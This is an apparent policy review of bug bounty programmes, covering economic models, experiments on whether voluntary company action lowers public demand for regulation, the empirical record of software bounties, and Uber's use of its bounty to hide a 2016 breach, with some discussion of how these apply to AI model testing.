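Gal-Or and colleagues treat hackers as ethical or not from the outset. In *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, Zhou and Hui (2026) let some hackers choose between reporting a flaw and exploiting it, and let the company choose how hard to look for flaws itself. In their model, a bounty diverts some hackers from attacking and shifts part of the company's protective work to them.

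Zhou and Hui found that bounties improve overall security, although the remaining attackers may search harder. A company can still pay the wrong amount for society, or do the wrong amount of work in-house. They also found that legal safe harbour for testers can reduce a company's payoff. If so, some companies have a financial reason to resist a right that testers want, even when the companies benefit from the testing.

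Zhou, Ma and Feng (2023), in *An economic analysis of third-party software reliability improvement*, studied platforms, such as app stores, that run bounties for other firms' software. They found that, under certain conditions, a bounty made the software less reliable overall and hurt end users. The platform and the software's maker sometimes had conflicting reasons for using a bounty. This conflict doesn't arise when one company makes the product and pays for reports.

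A company may also keep some of the search for bugs in-house because outsiders are not always the cheapest people to do it. Sprague and Wagner's *Economic Motivations for Software Bug Bounties* offers a basic model of why firms that pay bounties typically outsource only part of the search. Even when firms outsource only part of it, outsiders do some work that the firm might otherwise have done.

### What spam does to a bounty

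A bounty is worth less when engineers spend their time reading useless reports. AI tools have made such reports easy to produce, and several bounty platforms have made reporting harder in response. Immunefi, for example, limits new researchers to one report a day until one of their reports earns a payment. Cantina requires a deposit with each report and keeps it if the report is spam. Some software projects have gone further; curl, for example, ended its bounty.

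Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, asked whether such rules help the vendors they are meant to protect. They added two costs to the model by Gal-Or and colleagues. Researchers spend time or money to take part, and join only if the expected reward covers it. The vendor pays to triage reports, and this cost grows with researchers' total search effort. Attackers bear neither cost, because they can exploit a flaw without submitting a report.

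Stricter rules drive some researchers away, so the vendor has fewer reports to read but attackers face less competition to find bugs. In the model's base case, ten attackers compete with about 26 researchers. When the cost of taking part rises by 36% and the bounty stays the same, only about nine researchers remain. Each of them searches harder, but their total effort falls by about 60%.

If triage were free, this change would raise the vendor's costs from 13.1 to 14.3 units. The vendor breaks even when triage costs about 0.21 units per unit of search effort, and gains when it costs more. At 0.4, the vendor's costs fall from 16.8 to 15.7. The break-even point is higher for vendors that would lose more from an attack, so rules against spam are most likely to harm those vendors.

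In the base case, a vendor that adjusts its bounty whenever the rules change never gains from stricter rules, because it can offer less money if it wants fewer researchers. Oyama and colleagues therefore think that whether real companies gain from stricter rules depends partly on how quickly they change their rewards.

A platform could easily miss the damage because, in the base case, each remaining expert's chance of being the first to find a given severe flaw rises from 1.7% to 2.3%. A report on the programme could truthfully show researchers working harder and getting better results, even while attackers find more of the flaws.

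The main weakness of this model is that it contains no spam. Every report comes from a genuine search, so the model leaves out the benefit of deterring worthless reports. It does show the harm of deterring good researchers. Oyama and colleagues favour filters that remove worthless reports directly, as long as they seldom reject real ones. They also give vendors a cautious test. A rule has helped if it saves more on triage and bounties than the cost of one attack multiplied by the number of valid severe reports lost. A rule that fails this test may still have helped, because attackers would not have found every flaw in the missing reports.

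Gal-Or and colleagues note that AI can also make searching for vulnerabilities easier for both ethical hackers and attackers. If attackers benefit more, the vendor has to offer larger bounties to keep up. AI can help engineers draft repairs, but people usually still have to check that a repair is safe to deploy. A company overwhelmed by reports gets less protection from its bounty, so it has less reason to rely on the bounty and release early. Spam therefore makes a bounty less useful both as a substitute for testing before release and as a supplement to it.

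Both models also assume that ethical hackers and attackers race to find the same flaws. Oyama and colleagues cite data from the research organisation RAND in which a second party found fewer than 1% of flaws within 90 days and about 40% over 14 years. If the two groups mostly find different flaws, a bounty prevents fewer attacks than the models suggest. More of the bounty's value to the company would then come from control over disclosure, as in the third row of the table.

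### Pre-emption as a game

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) treats pre-emption as a problem of deterring entry, like that of an established firm trying to keep out a competitor. Here the possible entrants are consumers who could campaign for a law. Because campaigning is costly, firms can discourage it by restraining themselves enough that a law would add little.

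Suppose a law would give consumers protection worth 10 units, and a campaign certain to win it would cost them 4, leaving them with a net gain of 6. If firms voluntarily provide protection worth slightly more than 6, consumers are better off not campaigning, and the firms avoid providing the full 10.

The working-paper version of *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* sets out conditions under which this kind of pre-emption harms nobody and benefits somebody, once the costs of influencing policy are included. But the result depends on what consumers could have gained by campaigning. If the campaign cost 9 units instead of 4, firms could prevent it by offering protection worth just over 1. Consumers would be no worse off than if they had campaigned, but they would have very little protection.

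The threat of law also has to be believable. Maxwell and colleagues measured that threat by membership of conservation groups, and found that a greater threat led firms to release fewer toxic chemicals. Campaigners for AI legislation may therefore improve voluntary programmes even if no law passes.

*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) added time to the problem, with a game in which a firm can regulate itself or a regulator can impose rules on it. Both prefer self-regulation to public regulation, which brings extra administrative costs, but the firm would rather do nothing. The regulator waits if she expects the firm to act soon, but the firm has no reason to act unless she might eventually impose rules.

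Neither can settle on a fixed plan, so in equilibrium each acts at an unpredictable moment. A 2015 working-paper version by Egorov and Harstad gives the expected delay as

(1/r) / (c/k + s/q − 1)

where r is the yearly discount rate, the rate at which people value future benefits less than present ones. The firm's yearly cost of self-regulation is c, and public regulation would cost it a further k. The regulator gains s a year from self-regulation, but loses q of that if she has to impose the rules herself.

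With a discount rate of 5%, c twice k, and s four times q, the average delay is four years, and there is a 40% chance that it ends in public regulation. If regulating becomes twice as costly for the regulator, the average delay rises to 6.7 years, but the chance of public regulation rises to 67%. The firm becomes less likely to regulate itself because it knows the regulator is reluctant to act, so the regulator has to step in more often.

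Without the option of self-regulation, the regulator in this model would act immediately. The option saves administrative costs, but she gains nothing overall because the loss from the delay equals the savings. The firm benefits, but activists lose because they wait longer for the same protection. In the four-year example, the delay reduces the value of that protection to them by about a sixth.

The result reverses when no regulator is ready to act. Activists can then pressure a firm only through boycotts and similar campaigns, so they benefit when the firm can regulate itself. Egorov and Harstad give the example of Shell, which in 1995 gave in to protests over its plan to sink an old oil storage facility at sea. Likewise, a voluntary testing programme might be a real gain in a country with no prospect of an AI law, but might delay the law in a country that is about to pass one.

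These models explain why firms might try to pre-empt a law, but it takes experiments to test whether people respond as the firms hope. One such study, *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, found that modest voluntary programmes reduced demand for stricter rules.

The game also leaves out the best argument on the other side, that testing gives lawmakers evidence. Egorov and Harstad assume that everyone already knows the costs and benefits, so nobody can learn from a test. If published findings convinced the regulator that the benefits were 50% larger than she had thought, the average delay in the four-year example would fall to just under three years.

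### Where the assumptions fail for AI models

Zhou and Hui assume that the company fixes a flaw or works around it as soon as someone reports it. A jailbreak may not have a discrete fix. Engineers can block one wording but leave many others that work, or retrain the model and find that the weakness has returned in a slightly different form.

This especially weakens the discovery channel. In the model by Gal-Or and colleagues, an ethical hacker who finds a flaw before attackers do keeps it from them. But an attacker who misses one jailbreak may quickly find another. The company still benefits from controlling disclosure, because a confidential jailbreak embarrasses it less than a public one. A bounty for faults that the company cannot repair could therefore do more to keep them secret than to improve safety. The exception is when engineers use many reports to build a defence against a whole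 class of attacks, as Rethink Priorities hoped they would.

The effect on release timing is also less clear when outsiders test a model before release, as some AI companies have allowed, because the release-timing result is about a bounty that begins after the product is on sale. Earlier outside testing gives the company more information before it chooses a date, and it might delay the release after a serious finding.

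The harm may also fall on third parties. Someone who loses money to an AI-assisted fraud may never have used the model, and the company may lose nothing. Its own losses are then a poor guide to how long it should test. The reassuring version of pre-emption also leaves out third parties. In the earlier example, consumers accepted protection worth just over 6 because winning 10 would have cost them 4. People who would have benefited from the law without paying for the campaign get 6 instead of 10.

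Egorov and Harstad also assume that self-regulation is permanent and protects people as well as public regulation would. A bounty is much weaker, because a company can close it or narrow its scope, and it covers only faults that somebody finds and reports. If a regulator holds back because of a bounty, the public loses more than in their model.

The release-date illustration can combine the two kinds of model. Suppose a severe flaw does 300 units of harm, but the vendor bears only 100 of them. Without a bounty, the vendor releases in week 16.1 and the chance of exploitation is 10%. A law that made the vendor pay for all the harm would delay release to week 27.1 and reduce the chance to 3.3%. With a bounty that prevents 40% of exploits, the vendor releases earlier, in week 11.0 without the law and week 22.0 with it, so the chance of exploitation stays at 10% and 3.3% respectively.

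In this example, the bounty brings products to users sooner and does not make exploitation more likely under either legal regime. But if the bounty persuaded legislators that the law was unnecessary, exploitation would be three times as likely. Real liability rules are harder to design well than this one. Zhou and Hui found that penalties for breaches can make a company's choices less efficient, and suggested that combining them with subsidies for bounties, adjusted to the type of firm, might work better.

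## Experiments on whether voluntary company action lowers demand for law

Researchers test whether people want a law less once firms have acted by describing a voluntary programme to them and asking whether the government should still step in. Most experiments so far deal with the environment. In the most detailed set, support for strict rules fell clearly when a whole industry acted but barely changed when half of it did. Other experiments found no effect on average, or found that a company's example could make people want a law more.

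### Six strict rules

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz report experiments on American voters, environmental activists and government officials. Participants gave their views on strict rules from a set of six. Five would ban genetically modified food, neonic insecticides, plastic packaging for food and drink, the sale of bluefin tuna, and wind turbines in places where they might put birds at risk. The sixth would require every new car to get at least 60 miles per gallon.

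Each person answered three versions of the same question about a rule. The first gave an argument for the rule and one against it, and mentioned no voluntary action. The second asked people to suppose that companies had voluntarily taken some step. The third kept the same step but changed how many companies took it.

The programmes differed in breadth and depth. Broad programmes included every company in the industry, and narrow ones included half. Deep programmes asked more of companies than shallow ones. For tuna, the deep version had fishing companies stay out of 40% of the waters where bluefin live, and the shallow version 20%. Some shallow programmes were still quite ambitious. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) point out in *Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* that only 2% to 3% of the world's oceans were then closed to tuna fishing. The shallow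 promise on cars, however, was 40 miles per gallon, which was close to what the law already required.

The researchers scored support for each rule from 0 to 100. Some of the activists were connected with the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, and others had signed an online petition about climate change.

| Group | People | Support before any programme | Fall after a broad programme | Fall after a narrow programme |
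|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Audubon affiliates | 2,374 | 69 | 20 if deep, 14 if shallow | 2 to 3 |
| Petition signers | 1,722 | 76 | 18 if deep, 11 if shallow | Almost none |
| US public | 1,708 | 50 | 10 to 11 | 2 to 3 |
| Government officials (two samples) | 923 and 608 | 39 | 9 to 11 | Smaller |

A broad and deep programme lowered support for a law among the Audubon affiliates from 69 to 49, about the same as the general public's support before hearing of any programme. The affiliates had joined the society, given it money or signed up for its political alerts, so weak interest in the subject probably doesn't explain the drop. They may have wanted more tuna in the sea and cared less about how that was achieved. Coser would have called this a realistic conflict.

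A fall in support for a law is therefore not always bad news. Respondents were told to suppose that the companies really would stay out of 40% of the waters, which would leave a ban less to achieve. The worry about pre-emption is that people might respond in the same way to a promise that companies don't keep, or one that achieves much less than it seems to.

The public's responses give some grounds for that worry. Activists' responses to deep and shallow programmes differed by 6 or 7 points, but the public's support for law fell about as much with either. An industry that only wanted to calm voters would therefore have little reason to pay for a deep programme.

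### Why half an industry is not enough

Narrow programmes had a small effect, probably because they leave companies for a law to regulate, such as the half of the fishing fleet that carries on as before. The questions also made this gap obvious by stating that the other companies were doing nothing.

The order of the questions also mattered. Half of the activists read about the broad programme first, and for them the narrow one had no effect or slightly raised support for the rule. Apparently, action by half the industry impressed them less after they had imagined the whole industry acting. Among Audubon affiliates who read about the narrow programme first, support fell by 6 points if it was deep and 3 if it was shallow. The corresponding falls among petition signers were 4 and 2 points.

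This matters for AI because people who read about one company's bounty seldom compare it with an industry-wide programme. The drops of 2 to 6 points are a better guide to their reaction than the averages in the table, though these drops are still much smaller than the effect of a broad programme.

Asking people the same question three times might also have hinted that they should change their answers. If they had been learning what the researchers wanted, the effect should have grown from one issue to the next, but it didn't. For a broad and deep programme, Audubon affiliates' support fell by 20 points on the first issue, 21 on the second and 20 on the third. This doesn't rule out a hint within a single issue, where the change in wording was obvious.

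Malhotra and colleagues invited about 10,000 officials to each survey, but only 9% completed the first and 6% the second. More than three-quarters of the respondents worked in local government, in jobs such as council member or mayor, and fewer than 150 across both samples worked at the federal level. The invitations did not mention the environment, so they shouldn't have attracted officials with strong views about it. In the first sample, the effects were also much the same at each level of government. Even so, the results are stronger evidence about local officials than about members of Congress.

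### When a company's example raises support

Across two studies in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, Dana and Nadler (2019) found instead that an announced change in corporate practice can increase support for legislation, although the effect varied with people's politics. They had considered two ways people might respond when companies adopt a contested practice, such as selling only cage-free eggs. People might want a law less because they think the private sector has the problem in hand, or want one more because the announcement alerts them to a problem they had not thought about. Dana and Nadler suggested that legislators could use companies' endorsements when explaining a bill to the public.

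These results may differ from the earlier ones because participants were judging different kinds of law. Dana and Nadler asked about a law requiring the practice a company had just adopted. If a restaurant chain can manage without caged hens, a law against cages looks practical, and letting the chain's rivals keep using them may seem unfair. Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules that went well beyond what companies had offered, such as a total ban on selling tuna after a promise to fish in fewer places. A voluntary step could therefore raise support for a law that matches it and lower support for a stricter one. Neither pair of studies was designed to test this explanation, and the two pairs also differ in other ways.

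If the same pattern holds for AI, a company's bounty would help a bill that requires every developer to accept outside testing, but hurt a bill that lets a regulator block a release. Critics and defenders of bounties could then each be right about different bills.

### Accusing companies of pretence

Critics often call voluntary programmes a sham. Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, tested whether this criticism restores demand for a law. In late 2019 he surveyed 2,112 Swiss adults, asking each about either supermarkets, which use a lot of disposable plastic, or car importers, whose cars emit greenhouse gases.

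Kolcava randomly divided people into groups. One read a neutral text about a procedure in the Swiss parliament. Another read about the industry's voluntary efforts, in language close to the companies' own. The supermarket version named two real chains and included a promise to cut plastic packaging by 12,000 tonnes, or almost 5% of Swiss households' plastic waste. The last group read the same text followed by what looked like a magazine article accusing the companies of greenwashing, or making their business seem greener than it was.

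The accusation damaged the companies' reputation. People who read it rated the voluntary measures 0.68 points less effective on a seven-point scale than people who read the neutral text. They were also more inclined to say that protecting the environment was not in the companies' interest. But they were no more likely to support a law making companies report on their efforts, or one drastically reducing the use of disposable products or petrol and diesel cars. Kolcava found weak evidence that they supported compulsory reporting more than people who had read only about the voluntary efforts.

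After reading the accusation against supermarkets, people put more responsibility on consumers to reduce plastic waste. Kolcava suggested that people who feel they should solve a problem through their own shopping may ask less of the government. Support for regulating plastic was also already high, which left less room for it to rise.

The group that read only about voluntary efforts is the most direct test of pre-emption, and its support for regulation did not fall significantly either. Across the two industries and two laws, the largest of the four estimated falls would be less than 4 points on a scale from 0 to 100. In all four cases, the margins of error rule out a fall of 10 points, the size Malhotra and colleagues found among the American public.

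One difference between the two experiments may explain much of this. Participants in the American experiment were told to suppose that every company would deliver a stated result, while those in the Swiss experiment read what companies had promised and judged it for themselves. After reading it, the Swiss participants rated the companies' efforts as stronger but the measures as no more effective. If people lose interest in a law only once they believe that a programme works, an announcement may not be enough.

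Kolcava's averages also combined different responses from the left and right. People on the left and people with strong environmental views supported regulation less after reading about voluntary action. Among people on the right, support rose slightly, though not by enough to rule out chance, and it rose further after the accusation. One explanation he offered is that people on the right see a law as a minimum standard that should follow what companies already do. He grouped people by their existing politics, not at random, so some other difference between the groups might be the cause.

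This split may not carry over to AI, where opinion divides less clearly by party. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely American voters in which Democrats and Republicans were only 2 to 6 points apart on the main safety questions.

### What researchers have asked about AI

No known experiment measures whether people want regulation after they learn about an AI bounty, a red-team event or a set of voluntary commitments, though one may exist. The closest experiments each cover only half of the question. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) varied whether a technology company had safeguards for an AI system that might be capable of suffering, but measured support for the company's project, not for any law. Heinrich and Witko, in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, measured support for regulation,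 but they told people about the effects of technology on jobs, not about anything companies had done.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report the largest experiment on AI rules, a survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They used a conjoint design, in which people choose between two imaginary proposals that differ in several features at once, so researchers can work out how much each feature matters. The proposals put safety or innovation first, left authority with governments or technology companies, and operated nationally or internationally.

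Safety had the largest effect. A proposal that put safety first was about 12 percentage points more likely to win than one that favoured innovation. Proposals for government authority also beat those for self-regulation, but by only about a quarter of that margin. The preference for government authority came from respondents in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, and people in India and South Africa had no clear preference. For AI in the workplace, respondents across the seven countries as a whole had no clear preference.

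If these effects add together, most people would choose a company-run scheme that put safety first over a government scheme that put innovation first. An industry may therefore be able to win public support for a voluntary programme over a law if the programme appears to prioritise safety and the law doesn't.

The preference for government looks much stronger in American polls. In the AI Policy Institute poll, voters preferred required review of AI systems to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. The format probably accounts for some of the gap, because people have nothing else to weigh when a question is only about who should be in charge.

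The same poll included a question close to a pre-emption test. When voters had to choose between banning a local data centre and building one under no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban. When the alternative was a data centre with mandatory safeguards, 38% chose the ban and 47% chose the data centre with safeguards. Support for the strictest option depended on what else was available, as it did in the experiments on tuna and plastic. But the milder option in the poll was also a legal requirement. A closer test would have offered voters a data centre whose owner had voluntarily promised the same safeguards.

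Many Americans would probably be sceptical of such a promise. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults, found that 43% thought the rules AI companies had proposed for their own industry were mainly designed to benefit the companies, while 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public. A third did not know enough to say. When asked whether they trusted the US government or the AI company Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe, 56% were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. People without a settled view may be easier to reassure, and Kolcava thought strong existing opinions were one reason his texts had influenced so few people.

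It is also unclear whether reassurance would work through trust in the company. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which used a 2023 survey of Americans, found that people who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support regulation. The link between trust and support for stronger regulation was no longer statistically significant after controlling for how risky people thought AI was. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulating AI, but people who saw AI as a high risk supported regulation more. Both results are correlations, but they suggest that a bounty would weaken demand for a law mainly by making AI seem less dangerous, and that making a company seem more trustworthy might not do much by itself.

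### One company's bounty and a whole industry's

Given the results on breadth, a single company's bounty should lower support for regulation by a few points at most among people who hear about it. The drop may be even smaller, since the narrow programmes in the American experiment covered half of an industry.

It might be too low for two reasons. News about a bounty rarely mentions the companies that don't have one, whereas the narrow scenarios always did. People may also see a very well-known company as representing the whole industry. Someone who uses only ChatGPT might hear that OpenAI pays outsiders to find dangerous behaviour and conclude that AI companies in general do this.

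If every large developer ran a bounty, the prediction would change to a fall in demand for law of around 10 points among the public and more among activists. Critics should therefore worry most about pre-emption when permitted testing has become normal practice, which is also what defenders of such testing hope for. The public in the American experiment hardly distinguished shallow programmes from deep ones, so an industry might get the political benefit from bounties with narrow scopes and strict secrecy. A practice can also look more widespread than it is. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, scored companies on eight promises made in 2023 and found large differences between them, with OpenAI scoring highest at 83%.

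Campaigners who want a law might do better to talk about the companies that have not joined than to call the programme a sham. In the American experiment, telling people that half the industry was doing nothing removed most of the fall in support. In the Swiss experiment, accusing companies of pretence lowered people's opinion of the programme but barely changed their support for regulation. The comparison is loose because the experiments took place in different countries and used different questions.

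These predictions apply only to people who know about the programme, and most voters have probably never heard of an AI bounty. Suppose an industry-wide bounty lowers support by 10 points among those who know of it, but only one voter in 20 knows of it. Average support then falls by half a point, too little for an ordinary poll to detect.

Activists and officials are more likely to hear about bounties, and companies can tell officials directly. If bounties hold back legislation, they probably do so through these smaller groups. In the experiment, officials' support for strict rules fell by about 10 points from an already low level. Activists' support fell further, but they also paid attention to depth. People who campaign on AI safety may well read a bounty's rules before judging its value.

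Expressing an opinion in a survey is very different from voting in a legislature. The officials in the experiment had no lobbyists to face, no party leaders to please and no bill to consider. Kolcava treated the link between opinion and policy as a separate step, which his experiment did not test, and concluded that organised pressure such as petitions matters more than broad shifts in public opinion.

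Bounties also differ from most of the programmes that researchers have described to participants. A promise to kill 60% fewer birds specifies a result, while a bounty promises only that somebody will read reports and pay for the valid ones. The closest equivalents in the American experiment were voluntary labels on genetically modified food and free training to help farmers use neonics safely. Both leave the product on sale and set no target for the harm it does. The table averages the results across all six issues, so an overall fall of 10 points doesn't mean that labels or training would have produced the same fall.

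None of these experiments told people what a voluntary programme had found, so they can't show how those findings affect demand for a law. People might be reassured to hear that a company has invited hackers to attack its model, but alarmed to hear that the hackers succeeded in an afternoon. Lundgren and Tallberg's finding about perceived risk suggests that news of a successful attack could increase support for regulation, but nobody seems to have tested this.

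An experiment could fairly easily test whether bug bounties lower public support for AI laws. Researchers would tell some people that one AI company had opened a bounty and others that every large company had. Half of each group would also read about serious faults that testers had found. A third group would read nothing about bounties. Everyone would then say whether they supported a law requiring outside testing and a law allowing a regulator to block a release. Asking them again a month later would show whether any effect lasted.

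## The record of bug bounties in ordinary software

In 1995, Netscape began paying outsiders to report bugs in its web browser, and many software companies have since done the same. Their experience is the longest test of whether bounties replace other security work. It is an imperfect guide to AI because ordinary security holes are usually easier to fix than jailbreaks, so the case for relying on bounties should be stronger in software than in AI.

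### What the rewards buy

Outsiders can find a lot of bugs for little money. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) covers about three years of bounties for the browsers Chrome and Firefox. Google paid roughly $580,000 in 501 bounties for Chrome, and Mozilla paid roughly $570,000 in 190 bounties for Firefox. Of the repaired flaws listed in the browsers' security advisories, 28% of Chrome's and 24% of Firefox's came from bounty reports.

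According to the study, as quoted in Network Computing, rewards cost an average of $485 a day for Chrome and $658 for Firefox, while one developer on a browser security team would cost about $500 a day. Each company got around a quarter of its published repairs for little more than the cost of one employee.

That price does not include the work of the employees who read the reports and wrote the fixes, or the hours outsiders spent on searches that found nothing. Most people who earned a reward earned only one, and bug hunting did not usually pay as well as a full-time job.

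Critics and defenders can both use these numbers. A manager who can buy a quarter of her repairs for one salary has a reason to hire fewer people, but she could also keep all her staff and repair more flaws. Sridhar and Ng (2021) also found evidence that bounties are cost-effective, using a large private dataset from the platform HackerOne, where Ng worked. But bounties can be cost-effective whether or not the company cuts back its own testing.

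Larger rewards seem to bring in more valuable bugs. In July 2024, Google raised the maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive products from $31,337 to $101,010, after a decade with little change. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compared the 18 months before the increase with the six months after it, using data on 957 separate vulnerabilities reported by 487 people. In the table, "high merit" means Google's reviewers marked the report as exceptionally good, so a bug can appear in more than one row.

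| Kind of bug | Bugs a month before | Bugs a month after | Average reward before | Average reward after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | $1,507 | $4,175 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | $2,292 | $7,558 |
| High merit | 1.5 | 4.7 | $5,064 | $13,017 |

The clearest change was in the most sensitive products, where the study's figures imply that Google went from receiving about one bug every three months to more than three a month. But Google's monthly bill, calculated as the total number of bugs times the average reward, rose from about $53,000 to $202,000, while that number of bugs rose by 37%.

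The higher rewards probably caused at least some of the increase in valuable bugs. Wang and colleagues found a statistically significant jump in July 2024 for bugs in the most sensitive products, though not for bugs overall. Two other Google programmes whose reward tables had not changed showed no significant rise in any type of bug. But the researchers could not rule out other causes, such as a change in the number of bugs available to find.

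They also found that the extra bugs came from people already in the programme, who turned towards more valuable targets, and from a small group of very productive newcomers. The number of newcomers each month stayed about the same. Some of the productive ones may have left another company's programme, in which case that company's loss partly offset Google's gain.

All six authors list Google Research as an affiliation, and the data come from Google. The study's largest gap, which they call a major open question, is whether Google's employees and automated tools would have found the same valuable bugs anyway. Until someone answers it, the study is good evidence that money attracts valuable reports, but much weaker evidence that those reports made Google's products safer than they would otherwise have been.

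### Whether employees would have found the same bugs

Comparing what employees and outsiders report can partly answer the question. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) makes this comparison for Firefox and for Chromium, the open-source project that provides most of Chrome's code. It uses 25,358 valid security reports for Chromium from 2008 to 2022 and 6,066 for Firefox from 2012 to 2022.

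Employees submitted 52% of the Chromium reports and 70% of the Firefox ones, so neither company had left the search for bugs entirely to outsiders. In Chromium, employees most often found code that read or wrote outside its proper area of memory, while outsiders most often found code that used memory it had already released. The two groups also differed significantly in how severe their bugs were and in which parts of the browser they found them.

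Atefi and colleagues concluded that bounties complement the expertise of internal teams. Their study is the best evidence for that view in the software record, but Google's engineers might have stopped looking for one kind of bug if they knew that outsiders were good at finding it. Employees and outsiders would then report different bugs because of the bounty, and some of the outsiders' finds would be bugs that employees used to catch. Comparing what employees found before and after a bounty opened would help to separate this explanation from a difference in expertise.

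Outsiders also tend to report bugs later in the release cycle. In Chromium, 79% of outsiders' reports concerned versions already in general use, compared with 50% of employees' reports. The gap in Firefox was smaller but in the same direction.

Atefi and colleagues took the timing of duplicate reports as a sign that some fairly easy bugs were getting through development undiscovered. They recommended encouraging outsiders to spend more time on unreleased versions. Their finding fits the worry that companies release software too early when they have a bounty to fall back on, but it could equally be explained by developers missing bugs, as they did before bounties existed.

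Fixing a bug is worth most when an attacker would otherwise have found it. For both Chromium and Firefox, about 9% of the flaws in released versions were reported by more than one person. Repairs in those versions took an average of 81 days for Chromium and 74 for Firefox, so other people had some time to find the same flaws. If attackers search roughly as testers do, they were not about to find most of the reported bugs.

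Attackers may not search that way, though. Atefi and colleagues could identify only 37 Chromium flaws and 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had used. Those flaws tended to be more serious than the ones outsiders reported. In Firefox, 63% were critical, compared with 26% of outsiders' reports. The samples are small and omit attacks that nobody noticed.

### The case that bounties displace security work

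In *Bounty Everything* (2022), Ryan Ellis and Yuan Stevens argued that a badly designed bounty can keep insecure software on the market. Their work, published by the research institute Data & Society, drew on more than 40 interviews, according to Columbia University's SIWPS. They warned that bounties can use "a global pool of insecure workers" to support a business built on "rapid iteration and perpetual beta". In other words, a company can keep releasing unfinished software because poorly paid outsiders will help fix it.

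The interviews show that bounty hunters do piecework, and that the conditions for payment vary a great deal from one company to the next. Companies seemed willing to take help from a diverse group of people without giving them the job security and access that their main security staff have. The blockchain company Polygon once paid $2 million for a single report, but Popular Science's *How digital bounty hunters search for software bugs—and money* put most bounties closer to $200 than $2,000.

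These conditions could affect reform as well as pay. An employee who keeps seeing the same mistake can argue for rewriting the code that produces it. A freelancer usually can't take part in that discussion, and she gets paid for finding another example of the mistake. Paying for single bugs may therefore do more to get individual bugs fixed than to eliminate whole classes of them, unless somebody inside the company is looking for patterns.

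Interviews with hackers are much weaker evidence about why companies release software when they do. The release-timing model supports a conclusion similar to Ellis and Stevens's only under certain conditions.

Ellis and Stevens also objected to secrecy. In *Report Launch*, an online note announcing the work, Stevens described an industry that "encloses flaws". A researcher who sells the right to publish along with a bug also gives up a published report that would show future employers what she can do.

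Chromium and Firefox pay for bug reports and make most old reports public, which shows that a company can run a bounty without hiding bugs forever. Atefi and colleagues could do their work because of these public reports. But the evidence is skewed towards the programmes that publish the most, because outsiders must rely on company researchers or private data to study many of the others. The good results from the two browsers may not apply to a programme that keeps everything confidential.

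Katie Moussouris, who helped start Microsoft's first bounties in 2013 and was later chief policy officer at HackerOne, has made a related criticism. She still supports bounties, but has long argued that companies often open them too soon, before they can receive reports, sort them and fix the bugs they describe. A company that can't do this will pay strangers to report simple bugs its own staff should have caught, and then leave those bugs in a queue.

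Moussouris has also warned that very large rewards can draw skilled people away from jobs where they would prevent bugs. The Google study can't test this because it has no data on where the productive newcomers worked before. Its results suggest that the effect would involve a few very good people, since the larger rewards did not attract many newcomers.

Running a bounty takes work even when a platform handles the submissions. Plantin and Hurel (2025), in *The platformization of cybersecurity*, interviewed 13 people who manage bounties for companies and examined the extra coordination the platforms create for them. At Google, most reports don't lead to a bug, but an engineer still has to assess each one. A large company can hire people for this, but an engineer at a small one may have to choose between reading reports and reviewing new code. A bounty can therefore displace internal work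 unintentionally.

### How Uber used its bounty to hide a breach

The best-documented misuse of a bounty took place at the ride-hailing company Uber. Judge McKeown (2025) set out the facts in *USA v. Sullivan*, in which a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former security chief.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, was investigating Uber's security after a 2014 data breach. Sullivan joined Uber in 2015 and worked closely on its response, giving the FTC a presentation on the company's data security and testifying about its use of encryption.

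In October 2016, hackers broke into Uber again by a similar route and downloaded the names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people. Sullivan and other staff tracked the hackers down and pressed them to sign a non-disclosure agreement that described the break-in as research under Uber's bug bounty and didn't mention that they had taken data. Uber paid them $100,000 to sign and to promise to delete what they had downloaded.

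Nobody at Uber told the FTC. Sullivan later approved statements that Uber's stored data was encrypted, although the breach had exposed unencrypted data. When Dara Khosrowshahi took over as chief executive in 2017, Sullivan told him about the hack but falsely said that nobody had downloaded any data. Khosrowshahi learned the truth, fired Sullivan and announced the breach.

A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision (concealing a felony). His lawyer argued on appeal that Uber had authorised the hackers' access by paying them through the bounty, and cited testimony from Uber's in-house counsel, as the Daily Journal reported. The appeals court rejected this argument because the hackers needed permission when they entered the system, and an agreement signed later could not grant it. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to MLex's *Former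 Uber security officer denied US high court review of conviction* (2026).

The case shows that a company can use a bounty to keep a serious failure from a regulator. Uber already had a programme that paid hackers and expected them to keep quiet, so its staff could pass off a payment for concealing the second breach as an ordinary bounty. Hiding the breach protected Uber from stricter settlement terms for about a year. The FTC had accepted a settlement without knowing about the second breach, and once it found out, it withdrew its acceptance and prepared a new settlement with additional reporting duties.

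This is close to what critics mean by pre-emption, though Uber broke the law, which is an important difference. Unlike ordinary bounty hunters, the hackers had no permission to test, and they took a vast amount of personal data. Even without a bounty, Uber might have paid them and hidden the breach, since companies can buy silence in other ways.

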